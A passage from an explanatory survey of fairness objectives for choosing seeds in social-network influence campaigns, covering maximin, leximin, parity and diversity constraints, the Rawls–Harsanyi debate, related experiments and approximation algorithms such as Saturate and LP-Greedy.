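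Leximin's choice between two plans also doesn't depend on groups that fare the same in both. *Fair Influence Maximization* gives an example with three groups of equal size. In one plan their rates are 30%, 60% and 40%, and in the other 30%, 20% and 80%. Maximin selects the first plan, whose minimum is 30% rather than 20%. But if the first group's rate were 10% in both plans, the minimum would be 10% in both and maximin would be indifferent. The totals are equal too, so total welfare wouldn't break the tie. Leximin selects the first plan in either case. Likewise, an unreachable cluster like those among the political blogs wouldn't stop leximin from comparing the other groups.

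Papers define maximin differently. Rui and colleagues define the objective as the highest minimum and add no tie-break, so a seed set that wastes half the budget can count as optimal. Approximation can allow the same waste even under leximin. *Fairly Wired* (2025), which is about dividing electricity among households, counts a plan as a 99% approximation if it ranks at least as high as every alternative after the alternative's rates are multiplied by 0.99. In the example above, the plan that informs only 12 people meets this standard because its lowest rate is 10%, which is higher than 9.9%, so the second group's rates are never compared. A planner using an approximate method should check the rates it produces for all groups.

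Economists also call the maximin objective egalitarian welfare, a term used in *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026). The objective differs from the maximin share in fair-division theory, which is the value someone could guarantee themselves by dividing the goods into bundles and taking the worst one. It also differs from worst-group loss in machine learning, which is a model's average error on the group it predicts worst.

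### Maximin and equality

In the original 12-seed example, maximin gives both groups a rate of 20% because the planner can keep moving seeds from the better-off group to the worse-off one until their rates are equal. If moving seeds stops helping the worse-off group before that point, the gap remains, because maximin does not require equal outcomes.

A parity rule limits the gap itself. In *Fair Influence Maximization*, the rule requires every pair of groups to satisfy

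$$|u_c(S)-u_{c'}(S)|\le\delta$$

where δ is the largest difference the planner will tolerate. If δ is zero, all the rates must be equal. The usual name for the rule is demographic parity, but names vary. *FairSNA* (2022), a survey, uses "equity" for reaching groups in proportion to their size, which amounts to the same thing, and "equality" for a rule about who gets the seeds.

Suppose again that only four people in B, or 10%, can be reached. Exact parity then limits A to 10% as well. The planner can use only two seeds in A and four in B, and must waste the other six. This plan informs 12 people, compared with 36 under leximin, and B's rate is 10% under both. Allowing a difference of ten percentage points would let A reach 20% and raise the total to 20 people.

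Parity can require a planner to pick a worse seed. *Fair Influence Maximization* proves this with two groups of equal size and two seeds. Suppose each group has 100 people and each attempt to pass on the message succeeds with probability 0.5. In the first group, everyone is tied to one central person. In the second, 50 people are tied to a central person and 49 have no ties. Seeding both central people informs, on average, 50.5% of the first group and 26% of the second. To equalise the rates, the planner has to replace the first group's central person with someone else in that group, which lowers its rate to 26% and leaves the second group's unchanged. The expected total falls from 76.5 people to 52.

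Philosophers call this levelling down. Maximin never requires it, because lowering a better-off group's rate can't by itself raise the minimum. Plain maximin permits it, since both plans have a minimum of 26%, but either tie-break rules it out.

Becker, D'Angelo and Ghobadi (2023), in *On the Cost of Demographic Parity in Influence Maximization*, compare an outcome where two groups get 50% and 100% with one where both get 49.9%. Maximin selects the first because the worse-off group gets 0.1 percentage points more, but they suggest that many people would find the second fairer. They treat parity as a requirement to meet before maximising the total.

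They also construct a network in which one person can pass a message to each of many others, who can't pass it on, and every person counts as a separate group. With 100 others, a passing probability of 0.011 and one seed, maximin always seeds the central person, who is then certain to hear, while everyone else has a 1.1% chance. A lottery over whom to seed can give all 101 people the same chance, about 1.0%. Compared with that lottery, maximin raises the worst-off people's chance by about 0.1 percentage points and the central person's by 99 points. It also raises the expected number informed from about one person to two. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the gap between people matters in itself, or only the chance of the worst-off.

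### Diversity constraints

Tsang and colleagues proposed diversity constraints because they thought maximin could spend too much on groups that seeds barely help. To state them formally, let k_c be group c's proportional quota, and let U_c be the highest rate the group could achieve with k_c seeds if messages travelled only between its own members. The planner then solves

$$\max_{|S|\le k}\ \sum_c n_c\,u_c(S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_c(S)\ge U_c\ \text{for every group } c$$

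In the 12-seed example, A could inform 32 people with its quota of eight seeds, and B could inform four with its quota of four. The constraints are therefore 40% for A and 10% for B, and only giving eight seeds to A and four to B meets both.

The constraints give every group a floor, including the best-off one. Here they protect A's 40%, the share it could have achieved alone. Maximin cuts A to 20%, and its objective doesn't count that loss. In tests by Tsang and colleagues, maximin did surprisingly badly at meeting these floors. The researchers think this is probably because it concentrated on poorly connected groups, where each extra seed achieved less and less.

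The floors apply to outcomes, so a group doesn't need to receive its quota of seeds. If each seed in A also informed one person in B, the planner could put all 12 seeds in A. B would then have 12 informed people instead of the four it could reach alone.

Rounding matters when there are few seeds. Tsang and colleagues round each quota up. With 11 seeds, exact quotas of 7⅓ and 3⅔ become 8 and 4, and no plan can meet both because that would take 12 seeds. *Fair Influence Maximization* rounds down to 7 and 3, which leaves one seed free. But rounding down guarantees nothing to a group whose quota is less than one seed. With 12 seeds for 120 people, that means any group of fewer than ten, and a planner may be most worried about missing groups that small.

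The constraints also aren't designed to reduce inequality. In the 12-seed example they leave a gap of 30 percentage points, and they can make a gap wider than it would be with no fairness rule. *Fair Influence Maximization* describes a network with four seeds and two groups. One group has nine people, with a central person tied to the other eight. The other group has three people with no ties. If messages pass with probability 0.9, the plan that informs the most people on average seeds the central person and all three isolated people. This plan, which maximin also selects, informs 91% of the large group and 100% of the small one.

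The diversity constraints rule out this allocation because the large group could inform 93% of its members on its own with its quota of three seeds. To raise that group's rate from 91% to 93%, the planner has to take two seeds from the isolated people, which lowers the small group's rate from 100% to 33%.

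## Arguments for and against absolute priority for the worst-off

In the 12-seed example, a planner who follows maximin informs 24 people instead of 48 to raise B's rate from zero to 20%, and would have to accept the same loss to raise it to only 1%. Under maximin, any rise in the lowest rate outweighs any loss to the other groups, as long as they all stay above the old minimum. Most of the debate about this absolute priority concerns the institutions of a whole society, and much of it applies poorly to a single programme.

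### Rawls's argument from the original position

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, asks which principles free and rational people would choose for their society from a position of equality, which he calls the original position. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The people choosing are behind a veil of ignorance. They don't know their class, talents or aims in life, so none of them can hold out for a principle that suits their own case.
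2. Whatever their aims turn out to be, they will need what Rawls calls primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Each of them tries to secure as much of these as possible.
3. They have no evidence about how likely they are to end up in any particular position, and Rawls thinks they shouldn't invent probabilities.
4. They therefore judge each possible society by its worst position. Rawls grants that this is a poor rule for most choices. He defends it here because the choosers can't estimate probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and would risk outcomes they could hardly accept if they chose differently.
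5. They agree on equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and, for the social and economic inequalities that remain, the difference principle.

The fourth step is hard to repeat for the 12-seed programme. Someone who doesn't know which group they belong to still knows that 80 of the 120 people are in A, so they can work out their chance of hearing the message. That chance is 24 in 120 (20%) under maximin and 48 in 120 (40%) under the total objective. Maximin secures a minimum chance of 20%, and most people would care a good deal about improving on that.

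Whether the worst outcome is unacceptable depends on the message, since missing a job advertisement is disappointing but missing a landslide warning could be fatal. High stakes don't strengthen the case for maximin here, though. Each person either hears the warning or doesn't, so the more someone fears missing it, the more reason they have to prefer the 40% chance.

Judging plans by the worst individual outcome doesn't help either, because every plan leaves somebody uninformed. To arrive at group maximin, the chooser would have to know the chance of being informed within each group but treat the chance of belonging to each group as unknown. It is strange to treat that second chance as unknown when the programme has a list of its members.

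The veil of ignorance argument supports maximin better when people receive different amounts of something they need, such as cash. A cautious person might then accept a lower average grant in return for a better worst case.

### Harsanyi's reply

The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s and reached the opposite conclusion. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, restates it as a reply to Rawls. The person choosing has an equal chance of becoming each of the n members of society, and maximises expected utility:

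$$\text{expected utility}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}U_i$$

Under Harsanyi's rule, the chooser picks the option with the highest average utility, which is also the highest total if the population is fixed. Utility here means how much an outcome matters to the person who gets it. If a grant does more for a poor household than for a rich one, the rule already favours the poor household.

Rawls accepted that equal probabilities would be reasonable in complete ignorance if the choosers used probabilities at all, but he objected to using them without evidence. Harsanyi answers that nobody can avoid using them, because a person who follows maximin behaves as if they were certain, or nearly certain, to be the worst-off. In a programme with known group sizes, those sizes provide the evidence, so this part of the dispute is largely irrelevant.

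In Harsanyi's first example, someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires flying out at once. The worst possible outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin rules it out, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the job is.

Another of Harsanyi's examples is closer to targeting. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, while the common-sense choice is the otherwise healthy patient, whom it would help far more.

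That verdict comes from comparing final levels. Suppose the drug would give the healthier patient 40 more years and the cancer patient three months. If the doctor compares gains instead, the lowest gain is zero whoever gets the drug, because the other patient gains nothing. Leximin then compares the higher gains and gives the drug to the healthier patient, as Harsanyi would. But if the doctor can draw lots and compares expected gains, maximin equalises them by giving the cancer patient a more than 99% chance of getting the drug. Since most work on seeding compares expected outcomes, a planner can face the same problem when one group is very hard to help.

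Rawls defended absolute priority for the worst-off by appealing to Kant's principle that people are ends in themselves and not merely means. On this view, passing over someone because others would benefit more treats that person as a means. Harsanyi finds this argument strained, because denying someone a resource they had no prior claim to is different from using them, and putting their minor need ahead of another person's urgent one would fit Kant's principle even less well. His point has some force for a programme with a few places, since nobody has a claim to one before the programme allocates them.

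### What Rawls's defenders answer

One defence of maximin accepts that a rational person maximises expected utility. Teng, Wang and Yang, in *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, read Rawls as saying that losing primary goods is so harmful that even an expected-utility maximiser would protect the worst position. This reading avoids assuming that everyone is extremely risk-averse. It also makes the case for maximin depend on what is at stake, and Harsanyi had already accepted that maximin gives sensible answers where it roughly agrees with expected utility. A programme that relied on this defence would need to show that the people it serves could lose something as essential as primary goods.

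Rawls later moved away from arguments about risk. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he calls a defence based on strong aversion to uncertainty "a very weak argument". He first compares his principles with average utility, which brings out the reasons for basic liberties and fair opportunity. He then compares the difference principle with a rule that maximises average utility above a guaranteed minimum, and here he relies on publicity and reciprocity. Publicity concerns whether citizens can openly know and accept the principles that govern them. Reciprocity means, roughly, that the better-off should gain only on terms that also benefit the worse-off.

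The publicity argument applies fairly well to a programme, because "we chose the plan that does most for the group it helps least" is easy to announce and check. The reciprocity argument is harder to apply. In an economy, letting some people earn more can increase what is available for everyone, including the poorest. In the 12-seed example, a seed in group A brings no such benefit to group B unless A's members pass the message on.

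Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals, and that neither has made a technical mistake in decision theory. Rawls's model represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal standpoint that adds up everyone's utility. If Moehler is right, a planner can't choose an objective by working out what a rational person would do behind a veil of ignorance, because the design of the veil already determines the answer.

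### A principle for the basic structure

Rawls never proposed maximin as a rule for every allocation. In his 1974 article *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, he answered examples like the antibiotic case by writing that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle", and that it doesn't determine how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students. The article also defends maximin on practical grounds. Identifying the least advantaged takes less information than measuring everyone's utility, and people can more easily honour an agreement if the worst-off don't have to accept still less for others' sake.

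Rawls's principles apply to the basic structure of society, meaning the main institutions that together shape people's lifetime prospects. The least advantaged are those with the poorest prospects overall, who may not be the group with the lowest rate in a particular programme. For example, a peripheral group in a peer-leader network could consist of well-paid people who are new to the town.

Applying maximin to each programme separately can also leave every group worse off. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and two programmes each send out one message. The first can reach either 60% of A and 10% of B, or 20% of each. The second can reach either 10% of A and 60% of B, or 20% of each. A planner who applies maximin to each programme separately chooses 20% of each both times, so members of each group receive an average of 0.4 messages. Choosing the option with the higher total reach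 in each programme raises that average to 0.7 for both groups. A planner who applied maximin to the two programmes together would also choose those options.

The result changes if B does badly in both programmes. Choosing the higher total then gives the average member of A 1.2 messages and the average member of B 0.2, while maximin gives each 0.4. The case for applying maximin to one programme is therefore strongest when the group it protects also does badly in other programmes.

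Harsanyi calls the macro defence "singularly inept". He points out that his medical example becomes a question of national policy if it involves dividing doctors and hospitals among hundreds of thousands of patients. He also asks at what number of people the principles of morality would change. Rawls's distinction doesn't need such a number, because it concerns an institution's role, not its size. But a national health system plausibly belongs to the basic structure, so the enlarged example still counts against Rawls.

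It is hard to say whether some allocation algorithms belong to the basic structure. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes that some scholars limit the basic structure to legally coercive institutions, which excludes private companies, while others define it more broadly. A charity choosing five peer leaders falls outside it on almost any account, but a system that decides who gets public housing throughout a country much more plausibly falls within it.

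### The conditions behind leximin and the total

Economists have asked which general conditions determine the choice of rule. The central results are in Peter Hammond's *Equity, Arrow's Conditions, and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1976) and Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers's *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977). Both papers consider ways of ranking alternatives by the welfare of the individuals in them.

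Leximin and ranking by total welfare both satisfy the strong Pareto condition, under which an alternative is better if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Both also satisfy anonymity, meaning that it makes no difference which person has which level of welfare.

Hammond's equity condition separates them. Suppose alternatives S and T differ only for two people, i and j, and

$$u_i(S)<u_i(T)<u_j(T)<u_j(S)$$

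Suppose person i is worse off than person j under both alternatives, S and T, and that moving from S to T makes i better off and j worse off while leaving everyone else unaffected. A condition called Hammond equity requires T to be ranked at least as high as S, however small i's gain and however large j's loss. Leximin is the only complete and consistent ranking that satisfies this condition as well as strong Pareto and anonymity.

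Repeated applications of Hammond's equity condition can justify large total losses, even though each application involves only two people. Suppose one person has a welfare of 1 and 1,000 others have 10 each. By the condition, lowering one of the others to 3 and raising the worst-off person by 0.001 gives a result that is at least as good. Repeating this for each of the 1,000 leaves the worst-off person with 2 and everyone else with 3. This must also be at least as good as the starting point, although one person has gained 1 and 1,000 people have lost 7 each. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to reject the condition itself, because it lets the smallest gain outweigh a large loss even in a single step.

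The two rules also need different comparisons between people. To compare totals, a planner must know whether one person's gain is bigger than another's loss, but not which of them is better off. Adding 10 to one person's welfare in every alternative raises all the totals equally, so the ranking doesn't change. To apply leximin, the planner must know who is worse off in each alternative, but not by how much. Any rescaling of welfare that keeps everyone in the same order therefore preserves the leximin ranking.

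D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that if only gains and losses are comparable between people, strong Pareto, anonymity and a standard independence condition require ranking outcomes by total welfare. If only levels are comparable, and people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it, the same conditions leave two rules, leximin and its mirror image, which gives absolute priority to the best-off. A very weak equity requirement then rules out the mirror image.

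In the earlier example, 40% of A and 5% of B already knew the message. A planner maximising the total could have ignored those figures, because they add the same number of people to every plan, but maximin over levels put all 12 seeds in B because of them. However, once it is clear where each household would end up, maximin doesn't require a planner to judge how much more a grant helps one than another. Harsanyi thinks people make such judgments all the time and can often make them reliably, but he still sees not needing them as a real advantage in studies of taxation, where he would accept maximin as an approximation.

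These theorems concern individuals, so a programme that applies leximin to groups has to reinterpret anonymity as indifference to which group gets which rate. In the 12-seed example, reaching 40% of A and 10% of B informs 36 people. Swapping the rates would inform only 24, but under anonymity between groups the two outcomes are equally good. A planner who prefers the first outcome because it informs 12 more people is rejecting anonymity between groups of unequal size, whether or not they accept Hammond's condition.

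### The priority view and the objection from numbers

Derek Parfit described a position between maximin and the total in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it is, but a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh it. One way to write this is to maximise

$$\sum_i g(u_i)$$

where g rises with welfare but gets steadily flatter. Suppose g is the square root. Raising someone from 1 to 2 then adds about 0.41 to the sum, and lowering someone from 10 to 9 takes away about 0.16. The gain outweighs the same loss to two better-off people but not to three.

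Proportional fairness with size weights has this form, with the logarithm as g and each group's rate as the measure of its members' welfare. It informed 36 people in the 12-seed example. The priority view doesn't settle how quickly g should flatten, and if g flattens quickly enough, the view can come arbitrarily close to leximin. A planner who adopts it has to decide how many people's losses to accept for one worse-off person's gain. Under maximin the planner doesn't have to decide this, because the worst-off take priority however many others lose.

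The most common objection to absolute priority is that it ignores how many people are affected. One possible reply comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which requires a principle to be justifiable to each person separately. On that approach, many people's small complaints don't add up to one large one.

Even so, comparing complaints one at a time doesn't clearly favour maximin in the 12-seed example. Moving from the total objective to maximin raises the chance of hearing for a member of B by 20 percentage points, from zero, and lowers it for a member of A by 40. The member of B can have the stronger complaint only if starting from zero matters enough to outweigh a loss to the member of A that is twice as large.

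### What people choose behind a veil

Rawls and Harsanyi both predicted what people would choose if they did not know their own position. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) tested these predictions in 98 experiments with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland.

In the basic design, the students read about four principles, passed a test on them and tried them out individually for small payments. The group then discussed which principle to adopt, usually for about 25 minutes, and voted by secret ballot. The students could propose other principles. If they agreed unanimously, their choice determined which income distributions the experimenters could use to pay them. Each student then received a random place in the distribution. The 81 groups that reached a decision chose as follows:

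| Principle | Groups |
|---|---|
| Highest average above a guaranteed floor | 63 |
| Highest average | 10 |
| Highest average with a limit on the gap between richest and poorest | 7 |
| Highest minimum (maximin) | 1 |

A practice problem shows how setting an income floor differs from maximin. Maximin selects the distribution with the highest minimum, in which the poorest class received $15,000 and the richest $21,000. In another distribution, the poorest received $14,000 and the richest $31,000. If the five income classes were equally large, the averages would be $18,200 and $21,200. A group that set its floor at $14,000 would get the second distribution, which lowers the poorest class's income by $1,000 and raises the average by $3,000. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who compared this kind of choice to fire insurance. People insure against calamity, but that doesn't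 commit them to making the worst outcome as good as possible at any price.

The pattern held in Poland, where researchers repeated the basic experiment and nine of the 12 groups that agreed chose a floor. Seven more Polish groups failed to agree, but the experimenters asked for a vote after five minutes and ended the session at the first impasse. Polish groups also set much higher floors, averaging nearly $20,000 a year compared with about $10,300 to $11,300 at the North American sites. Raising the stakes, presenting payments as losses or leaving out any mention of justice did not significantly change the floors, although each comparison involved only a few groups.

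The participants were students playing for small sums, whereas Rawls was writing about lifetime prospects. Later experiments of this type also found little support for maximin. Teng and colleagues cite two in which 13.7% and 9% of participants followed the difference principle, and suggest that support may have been low because nobody in these experiments stood to lose anything essential.

In their own experiment, participants chose how to divide money between two players before learning which player they would be. They could give one player all 240 units or transfer some to the other, up to an equal split of 80 each, losing half of whatever they transferred. Both players then did a paid computer task that was much easier with a numerical scale on the screen. When only players who had received at least 75 units could see the scale, a majority of participants chose 80 each. More than a third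 still did so when the researchers reduced the disadvantage of not having the scale.

This shows that people protect the worst position when falling into it would leave them much worse off later, but not that they give it absolute priority. Teng and colleagues calculate that a participant who expected to complete at least three more tasks with the scale than without it would also maximise expected earnings by choosing 80 each, so Rawls and Harsanyi would both predict that choice.

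In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) found more support for prioritising the worst-off. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three computer bots, which most participants believed were human. The group's fields were of unequal quality, and the participant chose whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or maximise the total harvest by helping players in the best fields. Some participants knew which field they would have when they chose, while others chose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their field.

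Most people behind the veil of ignorance told the assistant to help the worst-off. Compared with participants who knew their field, their odds of doing so were 9.3 times as high in the first study and 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5 times as high in the next three. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The phrase "most disadvantaged" may therefore explain part of the difference in the other studies.

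The researchers also gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again, this time knowing their position. In the second study, some participants had chosen to help the worst-off but would now earn more under the other principle. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field from the start. Mentions of fairness predicted choices behind the veil much better than attitudes to risk did. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision made on other grounds.

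The results of Weidinger and colleagues can be partly reconciled with those of Frohlich and Oppenheimer. Weidinger and colleagues offered two principles, so participants could not choose a combination of a decent minimum and a high average above it. They suggest adding such mixed principles in future work. Also, in the version of the game that participants played in real time, the assistant following the "disadvantaged" principle mainly helped the two players in the poorer fields, so it wasn't pursuing strict maximin. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that almost nobody chose maximin when a guaranteed floor was available. This evidence supports protecting the worst-off, but not giving them absolute priority.

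### Maximin and disparate impact

An organisation might also adopt maximin because it has a legal duty to avoid disparate impact, which Tsang and colleagues link to maximin. In United States employment law, a practice can be unlawful if it excludes one group at a much higher rate than another, even when nobody intended to discriminate. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of disparate impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate.

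Like this legal test, maximin uses each group's rate and disregards intent. But the test compares the groups' rates with each other, while maximin depends only on the lowest rate. In the example from Becker, D'Angelo and Ghobadi, maximin therefore ranks rates of 50% and 100% above 49.9% for both groups, although the first plan leaves one group at half the other's rate.

Under disparate-impact law, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The challenger can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's purpose with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. Maximin has no equivalent defence. It also has a wider scope, since a planner can apply it to any groups, including regions or clusters of friends, while the law covers particular areas, such as employment and housing, and particular characteristics,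 such as race and sex.

A maximin plan can itself create a legally relevant disparity. If being a peer leader is a paid job, the relevant rate may be the share of each group that the programme selects. In the 12-seed example, maximin selects four of the 80 people in A (5%) and eight of the 40 in B (20%). Both groups hear the message at the same rate, but A's selection rate is a quarter of B's. If the planner used people's recorded race to produce that split, the programme could face a separate claim that it treated individuals differently because of their race.

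## Computing a maximin seed set

A programme that trains five peer leaders out of 200 people can choose among about 2.5 billion seed sets. Nobody can simulate the spread of a message from every set, so planners use algorithms that examine only a small fraction of them. A very simple algorithm has a strong guarantee for the total objective, but that guarantee doesn't hold for maximin, so planners must use more elaborate methods or accept weaker guarantees.

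### Why greedy selection works for the total

Greedy selection builds a seed set by repeatedly adding the person who most increases the expected total, given the seeds already chosen.

This works because the total is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the expected number of people that seed set S informs. If T is a larger set that contains S, and v is a person in neither, then

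$$f(S\cup\{v\})-f(S)\ \ge\ f(T\cup\{v\})-f(T)$$

This follows from the thinned-out networks, in which coin tosses have already settled which ties will carry the message. In each network, v adds only the people whom v can reach and the existing seeds can't. Adding seeds to the existing set cannot enlarge this group. Since the inequality holds in every thinned-out network, it also holds for the average over all of them.

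Suppose the best set of five seeds would inform 100 people. Adding all five to the seeds greedy selection has already chosen would close the gap to 100. With diminishing returns, at least one of the five must close at least a fifth of that gap on its own, and greedy selection picks a seed that does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most 80% of the remaining gap. After five steps the gap is at most 0.8⁵ of the original 100, or about 33, so greedy selection informs at least 67 people. With more seeds, the guaranteed share falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, but stays above it.

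Krause, McMahan and colleagues note in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives* that no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher share for submodular objectives in general unless P = NP. A fast algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If P equalled NP, many problems that most researchers believe are intractable would have fast solutions.

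### Why it fails for the minimum

Each group's outcome rate is submodular for the same reason as the total, but the lowest of several rates isn't. Tsang and colleagues show this with four people, none of whom passes the message on. People x and a form one group, and b and c form the other.

With a and b as seeds, half of each group has the message, so the lowest rate is 50%. Adding x brings the first group to 100% but leaves the second at 50%, so the lowest rate doesn't change. With a, b and c as seeds, the lowest rate is still 50%, because of the first group, but adding x raises it to 100%. Adding x therefore raises the lowest rate by 50 percentage points for the larger set but not at all for the smaller one, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

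A seed's value under maximin can therefore depend on another seed that the algorithm hasn't chosen yet. Greedy selection adds seeds one at a time, so it can miss such pairs. An example from Krause and colleagues, restated here for seeding, shows how much worse the result can be. There are two groups of 100 people, and the algorithm can choose two seeds. One organiser can inform everyone in the first group, and another can inform everyone in the second. Two go-betweens can each inform one person in each group, and they reach different people.

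Greedy selection first picks a go-between, which raises both groups to 1%, because an organiser would leave the other group at zero. It then picks the second go-between, because adding an organiser would still leave one group at 1%. The lowest rate ends at 2%, although seeding the two organisers would have informed everyone.

Fish and colleagues describe a similar failure on a network where people form a line. With seven people, two seeds and a passing probability of 0.1, greedy selection first seeds the person in the middle, which gives the person at each end a 0.001 chance of being reached. Wherever the second seed is placed, it can help only one end, so the lowest chance stays at 0.001. Seeding the second and sixth people instead would give a lowest chance of about 0.02, twenty times as high.

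### What no fast algorithm can guarantee

A better algorithm solves both of these examples, but none can do well on every network. Krause and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the best minimum, not even one that shrinks exponentially as the problem grows. Their theorem covers submodular objectives in general. Tsang and colleagues interpret it as ruling out guarantees once there are about as many groups as seeds.

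The case where groups outnumber seeds shows most clearly why the best minimum is hard to approximate. The planner then has to find a few people who between them can reach every group, and the best minimum is above zero exactly when such people exist. Finding them is a version of set cover, a standard intractable problem, and an algorithm that always achieved some positive fraction of the best minimum would solve it. With at least one seed per group, the planner can avoid a zero by seeding someone in each.

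When every person is a group of one, the groups almost always outnumber the seeds. Fish and colleagues prove a separate result for this case, using networks where the seeds can be within one step of everybody only if a set-cover problem has a solution. Suppose the passing probability is 0.1. If the problem has a solution, the best seeds give everyone at least a 0.1 chance of being reached. If it doesn't, somebody is two steps away and can be reached by at most two routes, so their chance is at most 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. An algorithm that always achieved more than about a fifth of the best minimum could therefore determine whether the problem has a solution. That fraction shrinks roughly in proportion to the passing probability, so no fixed fraction is possible for all networks.

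These results cover the worst case, and real networks are usually easier. Even so, a planner can't assume that the seed set a maximin algorithm returns is close to optimal.

### Searching for a target rate

One way to simplify the problem is to ask whether k seeds can bring every group to a rate of at least W. If they can when W is 50%, the planner tries 75%, and if they cannot, 25%. Each answer halves the range that contains the best minimum, so ten answers locate it to within a tenth of a percentage point.

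Krause and colleagues' algorithm, Saturate, answers the question by counting each group's rate only up to the target:

$$\sum_{c}\min\{u_c(S),\,W\}$$

Capping each group's rate at W and adding up the capped rates both preserve diminishing returns, so greedy selection works again. The sum reaches its maximum exactly when every group has reached W. In the organiser example, with a target of 100%, an organiser adds 1 to the sum and a go-between adds only 0.02, so greedy selection picks the two organisers.

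Saturate is guaranteed to match the best minimum only if the planner lets it exceed the seed budget by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. A programme with a fixed number of places can't exceed its budget. It can still run Saturate within that budget, as Krause and colleagues did in their experiments, but without the guarantee.

Tsang and colleagues' 2019 algorithm keeps the budget fixed and aims for a fraction of the target instead. It gives each person a probability of being a seed, starting from zero, and raises these probabilities in many small steps, using a version of the Frank-Wolfe method, a standard technique for optimising over continuous quantities. Before each step, a subroutine searches for a change in the probabilities that helps every group still short of the target. The search is set up as a two-player game, in which one player keeps putting more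 weight on the groups gaining least and the other shifts probability towards people who would help those groups. A final stage converts the probabilities into a set of k people.

As the number of seeds grows, the guaranteed fraction of the target approaches 1 − 1/e, provided the number of groups doesn't grow too fast. An algorithm from 2010 had already achieved this fraction, but its running time grew with the eighth power of the network's size, so doubling the network multiplied the time by 256. A practical method from 2018 guaranteed only (1 − 1/e)², about 40%.

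The 2019 guarantee is uninformative for small programmes, however. It includes a factor of roughly 1 − m/(kε³), where m is the number of groups, k is the number of seeds and ε is an error term that the theorem also subtracts from the result. With two groups and 25 seeds, the factor is positive only if ε is above 0.43, and subtracting that much leaves no positive bound, so the algorithm's performance at that size has to be tested by experiment.

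### LP-Greedy

*An Asymptotically Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Multiobjective Submodular Maximization at Scale* (Spaeh and Miyauchi, 2025) returns to choosing one person at a time. Greedy selection works for the total because there is always someone whose addition closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best solution. With several groups, there may be no one person who does this for all of them, but a person drawn at random from the k members of the best seed set would do so on average for every group.

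The planner doesn't know the best seed set, but can search for a draw that is at least as good. If x_v is the probability of drawing person v, the algorithm solves

$$\max_{x,\,\xi}\ \xi\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_v x_v\big[u_c(S)+k\,\big(u_c(S\cup\{v\})-u_c(S)\big)\big]\ge\xi\ \text{ for every } c$$

with the probabilities adding up to one. The square bracket is the rate that group c would reach if k seeds in a row each added as much as v does now. Everything here is linear in x, so a standard linear-programming solver can find the answer. LP-Greedy draws one person from the resulting probabilities, adds them to the seed set, and repeats until it has k seeds. Because a draw can be unlucky, it runs the whole procedure several times and keeps the best set.

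In the organisers example, the first step gives each organiser a probability of one half and each go-between a probability of zero. Suppose it draws the first organiser. The first group is then already at 100%, and the second step can solve the program by giving the second organiser a probability of only about one half, so the algorithm may waste its last seed. The chance of this happening in all of twenty runs is about one in a million. In their experiments, Spaeh and Miyauchi also multiplied the u_c(S) outside the inner brackets by ten, which pushes the algorithm towards whichever group is furthest behind. With that change, it always picks the second organiser.

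LP-Greedy guarantees an approximation ratio of 1 − 1/e − ε with high probability if the number of seeds is at least 108(m/ε³) log m, where m is the number of groups. This condition is slightly weaker than earlier ones but still requires many seeds. With two groups, it requires about 150,000 seeds for a guarantee of 53% (ε = 0.1) and about 1,200 for a guarantee of only 13%.

The experimental results are more useful to a programme with 25 places. On one of the Antelope Valley networks, divided into five ethnic groups, LP-Greedy achieved a higher minimum than Tsang and colleagues' algorithm, especially with larger budgets. The practical method from 2018 took more than ten minutes per run, so Spaeh and Miyauchi left it out of that comparison. Saturate did better than LP-Greedy in one test, which used a different grouping and a small budget.

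### One list of seeds per group

Rui and colleagues split the problem into two steps. The first uses a fast algorithm for the total objective to find a good seed set for each group separately, which is possible because each group's rate is submodular. It produces a ranked list of k people for each group, and those people need not belong to the group. The second step merges the lists into one set of k seeds.

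To build a list, the algorithm picks a random member of the group and traces the coin tosses backwards to find everyone whose message would have reached that person. It repeats this many times, and someone who appears in many of the traces is a good seed for the group. The algorithm reuses the traces in the second step so that it doesn't have to simulate the spread again for every candidate set.

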